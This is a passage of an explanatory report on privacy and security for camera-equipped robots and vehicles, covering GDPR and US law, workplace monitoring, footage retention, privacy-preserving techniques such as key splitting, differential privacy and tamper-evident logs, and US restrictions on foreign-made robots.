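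**Notice.** The guidelines recommend a sign with the main facts, such as who is filming and why, and fuller details elsewhere. People should be able to see the sign before they enter the filmed area, which is easy to arrange for a fixed camera but difficult for a robot. For example, a robot might travel at 1.5 metres per second towards someone approaching at 1.4 metres per second. If its cameras can make out the person from 20 metres, it will film them for about six seconds before they are within 3 metres and can read a label on its side. A large camera symbol would help, and so would a page on the company's website showing where its robots operate.

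**Retention.** Under the guidelines, a company should usually erase footage within a few days. The longer it keeps footage, especially beyond 72 hours, the stronger its justification should be. The company could delete routine video after a day and keep a collision clip until any claim is resolved.

Under the GDPR, a company must carry out an impact assessment before it starts recording people if the risks to them are likely to be high. The GDPR specifically requires an assessment for systematic monitoring of a public area on a large scale. A few hundred robots across a city would probably meet that description, though one robot on one street might not. If the company cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before it starts recording.

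Under the GDPR, a person the robot filmed can ask for a copy of the footage. The company may need a time and place to find the footage, and it may have to obscure other people in it. The right could still help a pedestrian the robot knocked over. Unlike the EU Data Act, the GDPR might give that pedestrian the relevant clip without a lawsuit, as long as the request arrives before the company deletes the footage.

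### Privacy law in the United States

In the United States, a company can usually film a public street from a delivery robot without first establishing a legal basis. There is no general federal privacy law, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) mostly acts against unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC was able to act against GM, which had misled its customers, but this approach protects passers-by less well because the company filming them never promised them anything.

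Around 20 states have general privacy laws, which typically let people opt out of the sale of their data. California's also limits what companies may collect and keep, and it covers employees, whom most of the other state laws exclude. The fines can be small. California's privacy regulator fined Honda $632,500 in 2025 and Ford $375,703 in March 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *General Motors to pay $12.5 million to settle claims* (2026). Oregon brought its case against GM under an older consumer protection law, because much of the conduct happened before the state's privacy law took effect in July 2024.

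Illinois has a stricter law on biometric data. A company must give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it broke the law intentionally or recklessly. Texas also regulates face scans, but only its attorney general can enforce the law.

A robot that only detects people would probably not fall under Illinois's biometric privacy law. One that greets family members by name might, because it has to scan a visitor's face to tell that the visitor isn't family. Whether the law applies may depend largely on where the scan is stored. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court ruled that Apple had not collected face data that stayed on its users' devices. Robot makers therefore have a legal reason to keep face data on the robot. This protects visitors, but it leaves the maker with less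 information about what the robot does.

### Workers filmed by robots

A warehouse worker may pass the same robots hundreds of times in a shift and cannot avoid them without leaving the job. For this reason, European regulators rarely accept an employee's consent as freely given. Employers usually need another legal basis for recording workers, and many countries add their own workplace rules. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

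Even a log without video can become a record of someone's performance. For example, investigators can use the log of the dropped crate to see exactly when a worker pressed pause. A manager with the shift roster could use the same entry to find out who pressed the button and how quickly they reacted. With a series of such logs, the manager could also see how often each worker stops the line.

In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, a body that employees elect, before introducing technology that monitors staff behaviour or performance. Courts apply this rule to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it would normally cover a robot with cameras. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. French employers must consult a similar body but do not need its agreement. Most American workplaces have nothing equivalent,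 although the National Labor Relations Board ruled in 1997 that an employer must bargain with a union over hidden cameras.

A works council could accept the recorder if the employer uses it only to investigate accidents and faults, deletes routine video within days and never uses it to rate or discipline anyone. It could also ask that one of its members be present when managers watch a clip. These conditions would probably improve safety as well, because a worker who expects trouble for stopping the line may wait too long to press pause, and may not report a near miss.

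### Safety records and data protection

Safety rules tend to require companies to keep more records, while data protection rules tend to require fewer. Companies can avoid much of this conflict by separating records by purpose. The retention periods below are examples.

| Record | Safety purpose | Possible retention |
|---|---|---|
| Live camera images | Avoiding people and obstacles | Seconds to a day |
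| Motor commands, faults and software versions | Tracing a fault across a fleet | Years, separate from names and shift rosters |
| Video around a collision | Finding the cause and settling claims | Until claims and investigations end |
| Random sample of ordinary operation | Estimating how many failures the triggers miss | Until reviewers have checked it, perhaps 30 days |

Precise safety laws also help. The GDPR lets a company process personal data when EU or national law requires it, so a legal duty to store specific events for a set time resolves most privacy objections in advance. UN Regulation 157 comes fairly close, with a short list of events and no video. The AI Act's duty to collect performance data is much vaguer, so one company's lawyers could read it as a reason to keep everything, while another's could insist on deleting nearly all the video. Lawmakers could avoid this by stating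 which records each kind of machine must keep and for how long.

Some conflicts would remain, because a company cannot know today which footage it will need for a fault it discovers next year. When Waymo learned in September 2025 that its cars might pass stopped school buses, older recordings could have shown whether there had been earlier cases. A company that deletes routine video after 72 hours cannot make that check. It could keep a list of detected objects instead, which contains far less about individuals but has the gaps described earlier.

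Quick deletion can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. If a delivery robot clips someone's ankle without registering a collision, and the person complains a week later, the video is gone. Blurring can also remove evidence of whether a pedestrian was looking at the car. Keeping an unblurred copy under much tighter access would preserve this evidence, but that copy could leak, and police could ask for it.

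Random samples are the hardest case because their purpose is to check periods when nothing seems to have gone wrong. The 5,000 one-minute clips in the earlier fleet example could show thousands of people whom the cars passed without incident. Recording people this way on a public street seems acceptable as a means of finding failures that nobody reported, provided that few people can watch the clips and the company deletes them soon afterwards. It does not seem acceptable in a bedroom, where a developer could instead rely on paid households in which every adult has agreed and knows that strangers will watch. That sample would be less representative, since a family that agrees to this may be tidier or more careful around the robot than most.

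## Protecting records and the monitoring link

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that run on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models and VLA models. One open problem they list is how to show what a robot perceived, planned, decided and did without exposing the people around it. They suggest combining several cryptographic tools that each solve part of the problem, but how to join them into a complete system is still unresolved.

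Simpler methods are already available, though each costs something in evidence, time or money.

### Collecting less about people

A robot can process its images on board and then discard them, so a remote hacker or employee has nothing to look at. But then investigators can't examine the images either, and the maker can't use them to find faults. According to Innovation & Infrastructure Review's *The Robot Is Not the Problem*, suitable hardware exists, but no major commercial robot maker offers on-device-only processing by default.

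If footage has to leave the machine, software can blur faces and licence plates first. Blurring seems to make footage only slightly less useful when the people in it are incidental. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, obscured the faces in a standard collection of photographs for object recognition. Models they trained and tested on the altered photographs lost at most about 1% of overall accuracy.

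Most of those models' categories were objects and animals, but a robot also has to understand people. In *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) studied tasks that include estimating people's poses. They found that conventional anonymization methods such as blurring reduced performance substantially, particularly when applied to whole bodies. Replacing faces with realistic artificial ones reduced it very little.

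Blurring a face does not always hide who someone is. *Faceless Person Recognition* (Oh et al., 2016) found that a few labelled photos of a person could be enough for software to recognise them in other photos, even with their head obscured. Blurring software also misses some faces. If it has a 1 in 100 chance of missing each person, independently of the others, a clip of 20 people has an 18% chance of leaving at least one face visible.

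Another option is to keep a list of events and no images, but times and places can identify people too. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of phone location data on 1.5 million people. Four points, each an hour and the area around a phone mast, were enough to single out 95% of them. Someone who knew where a person had been at four different times could therefore usually find the rest of that person's movements in the data. A robotaxi company that deletes riders' names from its trip records has the same problem, and making the times and places much less precise makes riders only slightly harder to identify.

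### Locking footage until someone needs it

A company could encrypt routine video instead of deleting it, and split the key between several parties. The video would remain available for later investigations, but no single party could watch it.

Suppose the company, a regulator and a privacy organisation each hold a share, and any two of them can recover the key. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 does this with a straight line. If the key is 7, the system picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. The company gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 11. The regulator gets 15, the height at x = 2, and the privacy organisation gets 19, the height at x = 3.

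If the company and the privacy organisation combine their shares, they can calculate the slope as (19 − 11) / 2 = 4 and follow the line back to 7. One share is useless on its own because a line through a single point can lead to any key. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

The main drawback is delay, because two organisations must agree each time someone wants to open the footage. If two of the three lose their shares, nobody can ever open it. Engineers also need permission to review a random sample, although the organisations could approve a fixed number of clips each month. The arrangement doesn't protect the footage if the company secretly keeps an unencrypted copy.

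### Counting without revealing households

A manufacturer doesn't need footage to answer some questions, such as how many households had a robot fall over last month. Differential privacy lets the manufacturer publish such a count while limiting what it reveals about any one household. It adds random noise, so that including or removing one household changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number the manufacturer chooses. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

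When each household can add at most one to a count, a common method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the factor is about 1.65, and the noise stays within 6 of zero 95% of the time. A true count of 400 might be reported as 397, which is accurate enough to show a trend, but a true count of 1 might be reported as 4 or −2, so the manufacturer could not tell whether any robot had fallen.

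Differential privacy is therefore useful for studying problems that are common across a large fleet, but not for explaining a single accident. The privacy losses also add up. If the manufacturer publishes 20 such counts about the same households, the total ε is 10 and the factor rises to about 22,000, which guarantees very little privacy.

### A log that reveals tampering

Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the log. To make changes detectable, engineers can use a hash function, which turns any data into a short code. Even a small change to the data gives a completely different code, and in practice nobody can find other data that gives the same code.

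In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, and its own hash covers both its text and that previous hash. The invented example below, with shortened hashes, comes from a delivery robot that hits a pedestrian.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:01, person detected 2 m ahead | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:00:02, speed 1.5 m/s, brakes off | 7c1e | 93ab |
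| 3 | 10:00:03, contact with person | 93ab | e05d |

Suppose an employee later changes "brakes off" to "brakes on". An investigator who recalculates the hash of entry 2 gets 4f20, which does not match the 93ab stored in entry 3. A more careful employee would also replace 93ab with 4f20 in entry 3 and recalculate that entry's own hash, which would become b816. The log would then be consistent, and nothing inside it would reveal the change.

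This is why an outsider, such as a regulator or insurer, must hold the latest hash. If the robot sent e05d to the outsider before the alteration, the outsider can tell that the log has changed because it now ends in b816. If each entry includes a random number, nobody can guess its text and check the guess against the hash, so the hash does not reveal who the robot saw. A typical hash is 32 bytes, so sending one every minute uses only 46 KB a day.

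Someone could still alter anything written since the robot last sent a hash, so the robot should send another as soon as it detects a collision. An offline robot has to wait until it reconnects.

The log can also contain the hash of a video clip instead of the clip itself, so the company can delete the clip on schedule, as privacy rules may require, without breaking the chain. But a hash cannot restore deleted footage. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an independent copy of the snapshot's hash could have shown the plaintiffs from the start that a record existed, but they would still have needed to find the data.

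A tamper-evident log also cannot prove that the sensor was right. If glare had hidden the pedestrian, entry 1 might have been "path clear", and the chain would have protected that mistake too. Faulty or deceptive software could also write a false entry. To check for false entries, investigators need independent evidence, such as a witness's video or data from a separate contact sensor.

### Secure hardware and proofs

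The hash held by the outsider is a simple form of commitment, one of the tools Gong and colleagues suggest. It ties the company to a record without revealing what the record contains.

Another suggestion is attestation, in which a protected chip signs a statement identifying the software the robot was running. This can expose a robot running unapproved software, but the approved software may itself be faulty. Everyone also has to trust the chip's maker, and fixing a flaw in the chip may require replacing it.

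A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true. For example, a company could prove that a robot arm's log contains no moment when the arm moved faster than a quarter of a metre per second with a person nearby, without revealing the log. Such proofs are feasible for simple rules about numbers, but proving that a large vision model produced a certain output from a certain image takes far more computing than running the model. For now, an encrypted recording and an outside copy of its hash seem more practical for most robots.

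### When the link itself is the risk

Encryption and hashes protect the records, but a machine's connection can also carry software updates and commands. A hacker, a dishonest employee or a government that orders the company to cooperate could use that connection to watch through every camera in a fleet or stop every vehicle at once.

A robot's security can depend on a single key. The Chinese company Unitree said hackers had illegally obtained the management key for an outside cloud service used by its Go1, a discontinued robot dog, according to TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*. The chair of the US House committee on China called the remote access intentional, while Unitree said its newer models were unaffected, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025).

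Operators can reduce the damage from a stolen key in several ways:

- Staff who only need to see telemetry get no power to send commands.
- The control centre signs and numbers each command, so the machine rejects forgeries and repeats of old commands.
- One person can stop a few machines, but stopping a large part of the fleet needs a second person's approval.
- A tamper-evident log records every command and who gave it.

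Requiring a second approval protects against misuse, but it slows a genuine emergency stop. A machine that can send data but not receive any would be harder to hijack, but nobody could stop or update it remotely.

### Unitree's telemetry and the exposed vacuums

In *Cybersecurity AI* (September 2025), Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre examined ten minutes of data leaving a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Every 300 seconds, the robot sent a status message of about 4.5 KB (about 1.3 MB a day) with battery readings, the torque and temperature of every joint, and the active services. The robot also had software that could stream sound, video and maps of its surroundings, but the researchers could not confirm that it sent any of these to the remote servers.

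The paper calls the robot a "covert surveillance node", which goes further than this evidence supports. A maker would need the status data to notice a failing joint across a fleet. The stronger complaint is that the robot sent the data without telling the owner or asking for consent.

Unitree replied that its robots are offline by default and connect to the internet only if the user authorises it. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent*, the company said connected robots send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's region. The researchers had described the servers as Chinese infrastructure. Even if Unitree is right about the location, an owner who connects a robot to Wi-Fi has not necessarily agreed to telemetry.

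The same month, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a more serious flaw that could let someone nearby take full control of several Unitree models. They had contacted the company in May and went public after it stopped responding in July, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. It handled a later report better. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* reports that the company fixed a flaw in its cloud service within about two months.

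Home robots have had similar problems. A software engineer accidentally gained access to the cameras and microphones of other people's robot vacuums, according to Rankiteo's *Unitree*. The Verge reported in February 2026 that the engineer could reach about 7,000 DJI Romo vacuums. DJI said it had found the problem itself in late January and fixed it with two automatic updates in early February.

DJI could fix the vacuums quickly because they were online, but that connection also let strangers reach them. IEEE Spectrum reports that Mayoral-Vilches advises Unitree owners to use isolated Wi-Fi networks and switch off Bluetooth. This is sensible advice for an owner, but the maker can't detect faults in the robot or send it updates if the isolated network has no internet access.

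### American restrictions on foreign-made machines

The United States has responded to these risks mainly by restricting where machines and their parts come from.

| Measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connected-vehicle rule | Cars with certain software or hardware from companies linked to China or Russia | Software ban from model year 2027, hardware from 2030 |
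| FCC listing of drones | New models of drones and critical components made in any foreign country, with exceptions | In force since 22 December 2025 |
| FCC listing of robots | New models of mobile robots made in any foreign country, with exceptions | In force since 28 July 2026 |
| American Security Robotics Act | Federal purchase and use of ground robots from companies that China, Russia, North Korea or Iran controls | Introduced in March 2026 |
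| Connected Vehicle Security Act | Sales of Chinese vehicles | House vote due in the week of 7 December |

The Commerce Department issued the connected-vehicle rule in January 2025. It applies to systems for wireless communication and automated driving, because officials fear that China or Russia could use them to spy on people or take control of cars. Carmakers can apply for an exemption. Ford sought one for the Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). The car's communication software comes from the United States, but workers install it in China.

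Volvo received an authorisation, but Polestar, which has the same Chinese owner, is leaving the American market. Engadget's *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* found no clear explanation for the difference. One Polestar dealer alleges in a lawsuit that the company used the rule as an excuse for an exit it had already planned.

Congress may go further and ban Chinese vehicles. Dautermann (2026), in *Foley Automotive Update*, reports a planned House vote on a ban and a dispute over which vehicles count as Chinese, since Mercedes is nearly 20% Chinese-owned.

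The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise most electronic devices, including drones and robots, before anyone can import or sell them. It keeps a Covered List of equipment that it cannot authorise. In December 2025 it added foreign-made drones to the list after national security agencies raised concerns about attacks, unauthorised surveillance and the theft of sensitive data, according to the FCC (2025).

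The robot listing followed for similar reasons, including the risk that someone could take control of the machines remotely. It covers mobile robots such as humanoids and robot dogs. Fixed industrial arms, underwater vehicles and medical robots are exempt, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Models that the FCC had already authorised can stay on sale, and people can keep using the ones they own (FCC, 2026). The listing therefore does not affect the data that those robots already send.

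It could also complicate repairs, because changing an existing model's hardware can require a new approval, which the listing generally blocks. The FCC only recently granted its first waiver for a hardware change to a listed robot, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

### Country of manufacture or flow of data?

The FCC's notice identifies the listed robots "by place of production, not by entity", so a robot made in South Korea faces the same initial ban as one made in China. The ban does not cover an American-made robot, even if it sends its video to a server abroad.

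Mothusi Pahl argues in *The Robot Is Not the Problem* that this approach misses the main risk. Every autonomous robot has to observe its surroundings to work, and the manufacturer can collect those observations regardless of where it built the robot. A patrol robot's customer pays for intrusion alerts, but the manufacturer may also receive maps of the site, use them to train its next model and learn about a whole industry. Pahl also objects that the proposed American Security Robotics Act would let a US-made robot run a foreign-trained or foreign-hosted model.

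GM's sale of its customers' driving data supports his point. But the manufacturer's country still matters, because the FTC could order GM to change its practices but may have little power over a company with no American business, and a foreign government may be able to demand that company's data. A manufacturer can also pass a test of its data flows and then change them in the next software update. FDD's *FCC Confronts Chinese-Produced Power Inverters and Robots* (2026) supports the restrictions as a way to keep hostile states out of critical infrastructure.

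These arguments concern who controls the software, which may have little to do with where the robot was assembled. The connected-vehicle rule targets the real risk more closely because it focuses on communication and driving software and on links to two countries. The FCC's rule is much broader. The Disruptive Competition Project, which speaks for the technology industry, says equipment from close allies does not raise the same concerns. It cites an industry estimate that the FCC's restrictions based on where equipment is made, which also cover routers and power inverters, could cost $4.4 billion over five years. The industry has an interest in a high estimate, but the objection about allies is reasonable.

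The rule allows exemptions, and by late October the government had approved robots from several companies, including a Swedish maker of lawn mowers and an Indian maker of warehouse robots. Applicants must disclose their ownership and supply chains and present a plan to move production to the United States, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). Such a plan may help American industry, but regulators learn little from it about where a robot sends its video.

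A rule on data flows could require the maker of every connected robot, foreign or American, to list what the robot sends, where the data goes and who can send commands back. Independent testers could compare the list with the robot's actual traffic and repeat the test after major updates. They would need the maker's help to read encrypted messages, but could see the destinations and volumes without it. Pahl recommends that businesses also sign contracts that give them ownership of everything a robot observes on their sites and require the maker to get permission to train on it. A port or refinery may have the bargaining power to insist on these terms, but a household buying one vacuum cleaner does not and would depend on the law.
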